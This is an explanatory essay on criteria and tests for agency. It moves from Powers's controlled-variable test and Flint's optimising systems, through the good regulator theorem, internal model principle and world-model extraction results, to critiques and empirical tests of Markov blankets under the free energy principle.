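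These subjects were told to hold something still, so the experiment could not show whether they had a goal. It did show that the test can identify the right goal among several candidates affected by the same movement. A search for the stimulus that best predicted the response would have picked the wrong one, because the chosen cursor's position typically had a correlation below 0.1 with the handle's position. The subject kept that cursor nearly still while the handle moved constantly. The invisible disturbance had a correlation above 0.99 with the handle.

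Measuring the response to a push can also mislead in another way. In a different run, Powers made the effect of the handle on the cursor follow a curve instead of a straight line. Most subjects did not notice the change and kept the cursor as steady as before, but their hand movements now followed the inverse of the curve. A plot of hand movements against disturbances would have looked like a precise law of the subjects' behaviour, but its shape would have come from the computer program.

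### Persistence and plasticity

Powers looks for a variable that hardly moves, but an older criterion, which goes back to Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, is whether a system reaches the same end by many routes. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea take two features from Nagel: *persistence*, the tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it, and *plasticity*, the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it takes a ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. It gets around stones and bushes, and it gets away whichever side of the pile it starts from.

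Babcock and McShea argue that this direction comes from outside the beetle. In their view, every goal-directed thing is guided by a larger *field* that surrounds it, and the beetle's field is the polarised light of the sky. They cite an experiment in which beetles fitted with shields that hid the sky could no longer find their way from the pile. They argue that the brain has the machinery for using the light but no fresh information about which way to go.

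The shield does to the beetle what the cardboard strip did to Powers's subjects, and the result fits his theory equally well, because a beetle that controls its bearing relative to the light will also get lost when it cannot see the light. Beetles that leave opposite sides of one pile travel in opposite directions under the same sky, so something in each beetle has to set its heading relative to the light. Powers's reading therefore seems better here.

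Babcock and McShea do not treat persistence and plasticity as enough for agency, which they say requires the guiding field to lie inside the system. They consider a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but say it has almost no agency. A swimmer has agency because the wish for quiet, which is a state of much of the brain, directs the smaller centres that move the limbs. They therefore say that a bacterium has more agency when it wanders aimlessly than when it follows a trail of food, since the trail takes over some of the control. They also grant some agency to a hurricane, because its rotation shapes its own eye, so their account gets one of the clear non-agents wrong.

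### Systems that optimise without an optimiser

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint treats the thing that steers and the thing it steers as a single system. He defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders, bricks and a blueprint together form such a system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it and still finish the house in the blueprint.

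A tree is Flint's best case for treating the system as a whole. It grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but it cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A set of moving billiard balls does not meet the definition, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle does not meet it either, because the water starts in the states that the cap preserves, and any water that gets out does not return.

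Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program can still return to 1.414. *The ground of optimization* puts every number the computer can store inside the basin, but with the step size given in the essay, an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and an estimate of 30 makes later estimates diverge. A tester who tried only numbers from 1 to 10 would see the program recover every time and could also overestimate the basin.

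The same problem is much worse for a building site, because nobody could list all its possible states, let alone try them. *Defining optimization*, a later research agenda, accepts that a formal definition may not be enough to decide a case in practice, and also looks for approximate methods. The definition also needs a way to measure how much smaller the target set is than the basin. Without one, a system that rules out a single state in a million could qualify.

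### A ball in a bowl

A ball resting at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push in any direction, as long as it stays below the rim. Hardly anyone thinks the ball is trying to reach the bottom, so it is a hard case for any account that relies on recovery from disturbance.

If persistence and plasticity are the only criteria, a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl counts as goal-directed. To exclude such cases, Nagel required the disturbance and the compensating response to be independent of each other. In the bowl they are not, because the ball's displacement determines the force that returns it. Babcock and McShea accept a falling rock as minimally goal-directed, so they have little reason to deny that the ball is too. They can still deny that it is an agent, because gravity and the bowl guide it from outside.

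Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, but a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom if its position or speed is changed, but not if a barrier is placed across the slope. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, since the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The two systems also differ in what Flint calls *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top of the hill instead, overcoming obstacles just as well, while no tiny change to the valley would do that. Flint suggests that retargetability may be close to what people mean by an agent, but the definition of an optimising system does not require it.

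Powers's test excludes the ball, provided that the tester's prediction includes the bowl and gravity, which are part of the physical situation. The ball then moves exactly as far as expected, and *S* is 0. If the tester instead predicts what would happen on a flat table, the ball should roll away, so its return looks like excellent control.

The step that blocks perception is needed to distinguish a thermostat from a ball in a bowl. Comparing behaviour with a prediction isn't enough, because a prediction that included the thermostat's wiring would also match its behaviour perfectly. A tester can insulate the thermostat's sensor without reducing the heater's ability to warm the room. Nothing in the bowl detects where the ball is and then acts on it. The slope under the ball would have to be both the sensor and the source of the restoring force, so a tester can't remove one and keep the other.

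### Goals that the test can miss

Powers's procedure starts with a guess about what the system is holding constant, and careful measurement can't make up for a bad guess. In a further experiment, Powers asked his subjects to hold constant some aspect of the four-cursor display other than the position of a single cursor. Some kept the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. He counted 16 aspects that a person could hold constant, though only one at a time, because there was only one handle.

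Suppose a tester checks each cursor separately while a person keeps the first and fourth cursors level with each other. If the disturbances are independent and equally strong, each of those two cursors sits at the average of its own disturbance and the other's. Each then has an *S* of about −0.7, well inside the range Powers found for uncontrolled cursors on short runs. The other two cursors have an *S* of about 0. The tester would conclude that the person was controlling nothing, even though the gap between the first and fourth cursors hardly changed.

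A tester can also easily conclude that a system controls a variable when it doesn't. A thermostat that keeps the air at 20 degrees keeps a glass of water on the table at 20 degrees too, so opening the window would suggest that it controls both. Dropping ice into the glass shows that it doesn't control the water, because the heater doesn't respond when the water cools. Some pairs of variables are harder to distinguish. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a moving target might be controlling the vertical gap between them or the angle of the line that joins them. To find out which, the tester has to move the cursor and target further apart sideways, which changes the angle produced by a given gap, and see whether the person's performance changes.

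Averaging over a long run can hide a change of goal. If a subject holds each of the four cursors at the centre of the screen for a quarter of the run, *S* is about −0.15 for each, even though the subject was always controlling one of them. Cutting the record into shorter pieces would reveal the switches, but on short runs *S* can reach −1 by chance. The tester can find a changing goal only if the system keeps it long enough to be tested, or controls it so tightly that even a brief record can be distinguished from chance.

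## Must an agent contain a model of what it controls?

Powers's test can show that a thermostat controls temperature, but nothing inside a thermostat seems to represent the room. A Go program seems different, because it works out what is likely to follow from each move. Several researchers have tried to prove that successful control always requires a *model*, a part of the system that represents how the thing it controls behaves. If they are right, a tester could look for agents by looking for models. The answer depends on what counts as a model, and the proofs define the term in very different ways.

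### The law of requisite variety

A *regulator* is a system whose responses keep an outcome within narrow limits despite disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby used a game played on a table to work out a limit on what any regulator can achieve. The environment picks a row, the regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome.

Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of weather, which would leave an unheated room at 13, 14, 15 and so on up to 20 degrees. A heater has four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. It keeps the temperature steadiest by adding 6 degrees when the room would be at 13 or 14, 4 degrees at 15 or 16, 2 degrees at 17 or 18, and nothing at 19 or 20. The room then ends up at 19 degrees half the time and at 20 the other half. Holding it at a single temperature would take eight settings.

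Information theory measures this variation in *bits*. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, so eight kinds of weather amount to 3 bits and four settings to at most 2. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* is

variation in outcomes ≥ variation in disturbances − variation in responses.

Here the minimum is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, or two equally likely temperatures. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the same law holds for *entropy*, roughly the average number of bits needed to specify which one occurred.

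The law assumes that if the regulator always made the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. Thicker walls could break this assumption. With them, the eight kinds of weather might leave the unheated room at only four temperatures, two kinds of weather for each, and four settings could then cancel all the variation. Ashby allowed for such cases by subtracting a further term. His example of a passive defence is a tortoise's shell, which makes most blows harmless without any response, whereas a fencer has to watch and parry.

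The law also gives only the minimum variation that a regulator can achieve. The heater reaches that minimum by matching its settings to the weather, whereas choosing them at random would add to the variation. So a good regulator needs enough responses and enough information to choose between them, but it does not follow that it needs a model.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that an agent must contain a model of what it controls. According to their abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. "Isomorphic" normally means that the two have matching structures. They inferred that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

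Their theorem is more modest. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator makes one definite response to each state of the system, so a mapping *h*: *S* → *R* relates the system's states *S* to the regulator's responses *R*.

The proof assumes that the state and the response together determine the outcome. Suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two responses, one leading to outcome A and the other to outcome B, and that over all states A occurs 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The entropy of the outcomes is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator chose the first response more often, so that the split became 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, which means the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between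 responses that lead to the same outcome. Removing that randomness doesn't change the outcome, and it leaves one response per state.

The heater's rule is such a mapping, from eight kinds of weather to four settings. But a mapping can be trivial. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it could assign the same action to every state. A regulator with one fixed response would then count as a model of anything for which that response was optimal.

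The proof also describes a regulator by the probability of each response given the system's state, so it assumes that the regulator can see that state. A real regulator has to estimate the state from its sensors, which is where most people would expect a model to be useful. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that others may be just as successful, but call them "unnecessarily complex". Their measure of success is also odd. They treat lower outcome entropy as better, so a heater that always leaves the room at 5 degrees gets the best possible score, zero.

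### What a regulator has to store

Control engineers have a more substantial result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Its standard form applies to linear feedback systems. If a controller brings its error to exactly zero, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

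In a simple loop with a gain of 49, a steady push of 10 units moves the controlled variable by 0.2. Suppose a different controller keeps a running total, adds half of the remaining error to it at each step, and subtracts the total from the variable. The error falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 and approaches zero, while the total approaches 10, the size of the push. The controller keeps that number even when no error is left. If the push grows by 1 unit at every step, however, the error settles at 2. To remove this error, the controller also has to store the push's rate of growth.

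The stored total is a model in a fairly ordinary sense, because it corresponds to something outside the controller. But the principle applies only if the error vanishes completely, so it does not apply to a thermostat that lets the room drift between 19 and 21 degrees.

John Wentworth repaired the 1970 theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He first gives the regulator sensor data instead of the state itself. The best response then depends only on the probability of each possible state given the data. This doesn't show that the regulator calculates those probabilities, since a lookup table from data to responses could behave identically. Wentworth therefore adds a delay. The regulator receives data and stores part of the information before it receives information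 about which decision it faces.

Suppose someone studies the evening sky, knowing that in the morning they can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. If the sky indicates a 70 per cent chance of rain, they should buy at any price below 70p. If it indicates a 72 per cent chance, the right decision changes only at prices between 70p and 72p. Because the price might be 71p, they have to remember which probability it was, but they can forget the colour of the clouds.

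Wentworth proves that the regulator's stored information must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the possible states if its decisions are optimal, it stores as little as possible, and the later decisions vary enough for every difference in the probabilities to matter. If the ticket always cost 50p, the buyer would need to remember only whether rain was more likely than not. A thermostat also faces the same decision every time, which helps explain why it can work with so little inside it. The conditions are strict, though. A system with plenty of memory could store all its raw data and calculate the probabilities in the morning.

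### Internal states as beliefs

An investigator can ask whether a machine's internal states behave like beliefs, instead of proving what a regulator must store. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a formal condition for this. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which a decision-maker tries to earn rewards while seeing only part of the state of the world. The condition requires an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world. When an input changes the machine's state, the new distribution must be the one that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, gives for that input.

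A controller might use a sensor to decide whether to light a room. The room is either occupied or empty throughout, and the sensor repeatedly reports "someone" or "nobody" and is right 80 per cent of the time. The controller keeps a count, adding 1 for each "someone" and subtracting 1 for each "nobody". An observer can interpret a count of *n* as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the room is occupied, so a count of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, 1 means 80 per cent and 2 means 94 per cent. Under this interpretation, each report multiplies or divides the odds by 4, as Bayes' rule requires.

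This interpretation fails if the count cannot go above 2, because another "someone" should raise the probability to 98 per cent but the controller's state stays the same. Biehl and Virgo accept only exact updating, so they exclude systems that reason approximately, probably including every animal.

The controller must also act optimally, given these beliefs and some set of rewards. Suppose it lights the room only when the count is above 0. That is optimal if leaving someone in the dark is exactly as bad as lighting an empty room. If leaving someone in the dark is nine times as bad, the light should be on whenever the probability that the room is occupied exceeds 10 per cent. That includes a count of −1, where the probability is 20 per cent. The controller's behaviour therefore limits which goals an observer can combine with those beliefs.

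Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of this kind. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. If someone moves the sensor into a cupboard, an observer can still interpret the controller as reasoning consistently about the room, though its conclusions will be wrong. Work on the free energy principle, by contrast, derives the model from the system's actual surroundings.

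The existence of a consistent interpretation doesn't exclude anything, because too many interpretations are consistent. The same count would fit a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, in which case a count of 1 means 90 per cent. It would also fit a useless sensor that is right half the time, in which case every count means 50 per cent. The useless-sensor interpretation works for any machine, including the one whose count stops at 2, and if every outcome also earns the same reward, any action is optimal.

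Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, used interpretation maps to repair the 1970 theorem, replacing probabilities with sets of possibilities. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. For example, suppose a thermostat's heater warms a room by 1 degree per step when on, and the room cools by 1 degree per step when the heater is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Once this cycle is running, the heater is on only at 19 or 20 degrees, and off only at 20 or 21.

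An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. After one step of heating, the room should be at 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief for "off" includes 21. If it reads 20, the thermostat stays on, and the belief for "on" includes 20. The new belief is vaguer than the sensor reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget.

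They prove that every good regulator has an interpretation like this, even if it cannot observe its whole environment. To get this generality, they accept that some of the models will be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer has to attribute the same belief to it at every moment, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Most of the interesting cases lie between the two.

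*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) discusses one of these cases, the Braitenberg vehicle, a simple robot whose sensors are wired to its motors. The robot may appear to seek or flee a light, but Horibe and Suzuki argue that the observer supplies the model and nothing in the robot implements it. They count such vehicles as counterexamples to the 1970 theorem. Virgo and colleagues can reply that the vehicles do have models, however trivial. Their theorem would then still hold, but we would learn much less about a robot from knowing that it has a model.

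### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues avoid this freedom of interpretation by comparing the model with the real environment. They define a *world model* as a set of estimates, accurate to within some margin of error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have such a model, in the sense that someone could calculate the estimates from its policy alone.

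The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. It takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

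Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

A tester can extract the model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70 per cent of the time. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door then opens at most *r* times in ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door then opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, the right arm is the better choice, because the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65. When *r* is 7, the left arm is better, because the probability of more than seven openings is only 0.38. A perfect agent therefore switches from right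 to left as *r* goes from 6 to 7, and from this the tester can infer, without seeing the door, that a push works about 70 per cent of the time.

An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

With *P* at 0.7 and *δ* at 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and at most 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even with *δ* at 0.9, the error is at most 0.065 at a depth of 1,001, so agents that can pursue very long goals must have accurate models even if they often fail.

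The bound is useless for goals with a depth of 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement through it, and agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The average error of the extracted models was still low, and it fell with goal depth *n* at about the rate the theorem would predict, in proportion to 1/√*n*. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 fully visible states is much simpler than a real setting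 such as a kitchen.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its proof covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise, and then pushed the door as required, would succeed half the time without any information about the door, so its *δ* would never exceed one half.

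However, Richens and colleagues stress that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, although it would never predict anything.

### Having a model as a test of agency

A system can have a good model without being an agent. A weather-forecasting program has a detailed model of the atmosphere but does not control anything. Biehl and Virgo similarly say that a machine that only updates its beliefs is not an agent, because it has no goals and takes no actions.

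Whether every agent needs a model depends on what counts as a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term to learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. The same difficulty arises with bacteria. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth observes that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, while their own models of the bacterium are simple dynamical systems.

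A tester who wants more than an interpretation could look for the mistakes that a model would cause. Conant and Ashby describe a cow standing in a stream of ice-cold air. The temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because its nervous system responds to the cold on its skin before the cold reaches its blood. Horibe and Suzuki report that *E. coli* responds to warmth by suppressing the genes it uses for respiration, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. If the warmth comes without the loss of oxygen, the bacterium makes the wrong preparation, a mistake that a doorstop cannot make because it does not respond to anything. When the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen reverses, bacteria can evolve to weaken the response, which is good evidence that the link between warmth and gene suppression carries information about their surroundings.

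A heating controller with an outdoor sensor can be fooled. If someone warms the sensor with a hairdryer, the controller turns the heating down and the room gets cold. An ordinary thermostat can't be fooled this way because it measures only the room. By this test, the controller would therefore have a model that the thermostat lacks, but few people would say that an outdoor sensor turns a thermostat into an agent.

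Richens and colleagues' extraction method is harder to satisfy by accident. If a system's choices yield accurate estimates for hundreds of different transitions, those choices almost certainly depend on what its actions would bring about. But a tester can use the method only on a system that accepts goals from outside. A thermostat accepts only a target temperature, and a tester can't offer a bacterium a choice between two sequences of subgoals, even though it steers towards sugar.

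## Can statistics find the boundary of an agent?

A tester who seals a thermostat's sensor or extracts a model from a robot's choices must already know which parts belong to the thermostat or the robot. Those parts are easy to identify for a machine in a casing but harder for a flame, an ant colony or a language model with its harness. One research programme uses data to look for boundaries, defined as sets of variables that statistically separate a system from its surroundings. Its leading figure, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, claims that a system with such a boundary will behave as if it infers the state of its surroundings and acts on them. If he is right, finding a system's boundary would also show that it has something like beliefs and goals.

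### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it and outside it statistically independent:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket),

where the upright bar means "given".

A simple example has three variables, each either 0 or 1. The outside is a fair coin. The blanket copies the outside correctly with probability 0.9, and the inside copies the blanket correctly with probability 0.9. The inside matches the outside if both copies are right (probability 0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so they match with probability 0.82. We can therefore predict the inside from the outside much better than by guessing. But if we know that the blanket is 1, the inside is 1 with probability 0.9 whether the outside is 0 or 1. The outside is also 1 with probability 0.9 in this case, so the probability that the inside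 and outside are both 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as the definition requires.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for networks in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The other causes matter because knowing an effect can link causes that were independent. Rain and the use of a garden sprinkler may be independent, but if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

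### From a blanket to a belief

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) divide the blanket into *sensory states*, which the inside does not influence, and *active states*, which the outside does not influence. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of the cell surface and the active states those of the protein filaments beneath it. They use this division in their argument for the *free energy principle*.

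The first step assumes a steady state, in which each state of the system has a fixed long-run probability. The *surprisal* of a state is −ln *p*, which is 0.11 for a state the system occupies 90 per cent of the time and 2.3 for one it occupies 10 per cent of the time. Random shocks keep pushing the system into rarer states, so its own motion must carry it back to keep the probabilities fixed. One part of this motion reduces surprisal, and another circulates among equally probable states. Under some further conditions, the motion of the inside and active states depends only on the inside and the blanket.

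The second step is to interpret the inside as holding beliefs. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average state of the inside and a probability distribution over the outside. In the three-variable chain, when the blanket is 1, the inside averages 0.9 and the outside is 1 with probability 0.9. When the blanket is 0, both figures are 0.1. An observer can therefore read the average inside state as a belief about the outside, and any change in that average when the blanket changes as a revision of the belief.

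*Free energy* is surprisal plus a penalty that measures how far the belief is from the correct one. When the blanket in the chain is 1, its surprisal is 0.69. The correct belief is 0.9, which adds no penalty, while a belief of 0.5 adds 0.51 and raises the free energy to 1.20. A system can lower its free energy by improving its belief or by moving to a less surprising state. *Active inference* is the theory that perception does the first and action the second. On this view, someone who moves into the shade on a hot day does so to return their body temperature to its most probable value, which works much like a reference value in Powers's theory.

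Engineers can also start with a model and build a machine that minimises free energy under it. This works even if the free energy principle isn't true of everything with a Markov blanket. A test of agency needs that broader claim to be true, because the tester starts with an unfamiliar system and has to find out whether it infers anything.

### Gaps in the derivation

The version of the argument that Friston published in 2013 does not work as it stands. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) points out that the literature defined a blanket in two ways, neither of which implies the other. One definition requires that the inside and outside not influence each other directly, and the other requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outside, sensory, active and inside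 parts are each a single variable subject to random shocks. The inside and outside never act on each other directly, yet the figures given for the system imply a correlation of about 0.15 between them even when the sensory and active variables (the blanket) are known.

The argument can fail even if both definitions hold. Friston claimed that the inside state always encodes some belief for which the system's motion reduces free energy, but Biehl and colleagues constructed systems with both kinds of blanket for which no such belief exists. When such a belief does exist, Friston inferred that it must be correct because the penalty for error has a slope of zero. But a penalty can have a slope of zero without being small. In another example from Biehl and colleagues, the penalty is constant and can be arbitrarily large.

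Friston and colleagues accept some of these points but deny that any of them defeats the principle. They reply that it applies only where both definitions hold and each variable responds to only some of the others, and they admit that early versions left this out. They treat the remaining penalty as the difference between exact and approximate inference. The first reply is a reasonable repair, though it gives up the idea that any boundary automatically has a blanket. The second is weaker, because if there is no limit on the penalty, a belief can be very wrong and still count as an approximation.

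Newer versions avoid the counterexamples by attaching the belief to the most likely inside state for each blanket state, rather than to the actual inside state. Biehl and his co-authors doubt that the belief then belongs to the inside. In the three-variable chain, the most likely inside state is a copy of the blanket state. The actual inside state matches the outside 82 per cent of the time, while the blanket matches it 90 per cent of the time, so the blanket alone is a better guide to the outside.

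### Which systems have blankets?

Suppose two neighbours communicate only by putting letters through a letterbox. After one has read the other's letter, both know what it said, but the letterbox is empty and holds no record of it. Although all their communication crosses this boundary, what the neighbours know is not independent given the letterbox's present state.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, found that this kind of problem is common. They studied the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, in which variables influence each other weakly and in proportion to their values. Even when the inside and outside interacted only through sensory and active states, correlations usually spread past those states over time. The blanket condition and the principle's restrictions on circulating motion held only for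 a narrow range of settings, which required a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in a living thing. They do not expect real organisms to meet these conditions more easily, because stronger or more complicated interactions should make separation harder.

They also object that the principle describes a system's average motion in a given blanket state, which leaves out how the system got there. Natural selection may increase fitness on average across a population, but this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. In the linear systems they studied, the free energy was similarly uninformative about individual trajectories.

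In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) considers their derivations largely correct but does not think they refute the principle. He agrees that a version about momentary states is unsuitable for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version about *paths*, or whole histories, would restore the principle's explanatory power. This might help because, in the letterbox example, someone with a copy of every letter that ever went through the letterbox would learn nothing more about one neighbour by questioning the other. But a tester would then need a full record of the boundary, which is much harder to get than a snapshot.

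### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Even if the mathematics works, a Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a scientist's model. Once the scientist knows the variables in the blanket, they can ignore certain others, and the blanket may change if they add or remove a variable. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between a system and its environment, through which the system senses and acts.

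Researchers have used the free energy principle to argue about where minds and living things end, and whether the Earth's climate system regulates itself like an organism. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that such work often borrows the scientific credibility of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets. In their view, the mathematical definition alone cannot settle where real boundaries are. If defenders add assumptions about what exists, their conclusions depend mostly on those assumptions, which need their own defence. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two uses lie on a continuum. That may be true of how scientists use models in general, but it does not settle which blankets are real.

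Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the principle is less general than its supporters claim. The "trick" is to choose a blanket after the fact and then redescribe whatever the system does as inference. For example, a stone in a field can be described with its core as the inside, its surface as the blanket and the air as the outside. If the surface screens the core from the air, each surface temperature corresponds to an average core temperature and a range of likely air temperatures. By the second step of Friston's argument, the stone then has beliefs about the weather. It would be hard to find a fact about the stone that could refute this.

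*One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that Raja and his co-authors' argument is valid but has a flawed premise, and that later work on the principle answers the issues they raise. Friston has accepted part of the complaint. Kearney (2026) reports in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* that Friston regards the principle as a mathematical construct that need not be falsifiable, while particular theories of active inference can be tested against evidence. This distinction is sensible, but it means that a tester cannot use the principle alone to determine whether the stone is an agent.

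### Searching for boundaries that move

*How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* argues that in biological agents, the boundary picked out by the Markov property is neither unique nor fixed. A caterpillar, for example, replaces most of its body to become a butterfly. Most work on Markov blankets had assumed that the same components always make up the boundary, so critics treated organisms as counterexamples, along with flames, which keep their shape while the matter in them changes.

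Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, drop that assumption. They describe a system with a few hidden variables, some for the object, some for its boundary and some for the environment. At each moment, their algorithm labels each small component as object, boundary or environment, according to which variables it follows. Labels can change over time, but a component can't go from object to environment without passing through the boundary. They concede that the definition of a Markov blanket is too broad to find objects by itself, because every component has a blanket at every moment. They therefore look for the labels that give the simplest account of the whole system.

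They ran the algorithm on four simulated systems:

- In Newton's cradle, five hanging balls pass momentum from one end of the row to the other. An earlier method with fixed blankets found one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly at each collision.
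- On a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object and put its boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. The object disappeared when the flame went out.
- For the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two centres and occasionally switches, it labelled the point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between.
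- In Particle Lenia, a simulation of particles that clump into something like a cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects. The algorithm found five, including a membrane and a nucleus, each in an early and a late form.

These results answer the objection that blankets cannot move, but they are less helpful for identifying agents. The second most common solution for the cradle labelled a swinging ball as the object on one side and as the environment on the other. For the fuse, the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, although the inside is supposed to represent the outside. Beck and Ramstead give the labels no metaphysical significance and value them for prediction and compression. Their implementation isn't yet reliable for prediction, because it treats the dynamics as linear. Parsimony picks out things that are convenient to name, which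 include flames as much as bacteria, so it doesn't separate agents from other things.

### A test on self-replicating spots

None of these demonstrations measured whether an organism-like object is independent of its surroundings given its boundary. Pearson (October 2026) measured this in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* The Gray-Scott model describes two chemicals spreading through a sheet. One is a constantly supplied fuel, and the other consumes the fuel to make more of itself, then decays. With the right settings, the second chemical forms spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die. These spots seem likely to have a Markov blanket because they are compact and interact only with what is next to them.

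Pearson took the average concentration of the second chemical in a spot's core as the inside, and its average in a ring just beyond the edge as the outside. For the blanket he used the *flux*, the net flow of each chemical across the edge. In about 96,000 observations of spots from one long run, the correlation between inside and outside was −0.24, or −0.19 after he allowed for the flux. Squaring these correlations gives the variance that the two sides share, so the flux removed about 38 per cent of it, whereas a true blanket would have removed all of it.

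A correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also used a measure of dependence that captures curved ones. It is expressed in *nats*, a unit of information worth about 1.44 bits. By this measure the flux made things worse, raising the dependence by 73 per cent, from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

Like the wet lawn, the flux has two causes, because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Suppose two rooms are each hot or cold, independently of each other. If we learn that no heat is flowing between them, we know that they are both hot or both cold, so measuring the temperature of one now gives us the temperature of the other. Pearson also tried the concentrations at the spot's edge, which are not an effect of both sides in this way. Using them lowered the dependence by only 19 per cent.

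The same problem can arise when we use the boundary's whole history. Beck and Ramstead say that the full path of a boundary separates the inside from the outside whenever the two don't interact directly. This holds if each boundary variable responds to only one side, as sensory and active states do. But their equations allow a single boundary variable to respond to both sides, and recording its whole history could then link them, just as the flux does.

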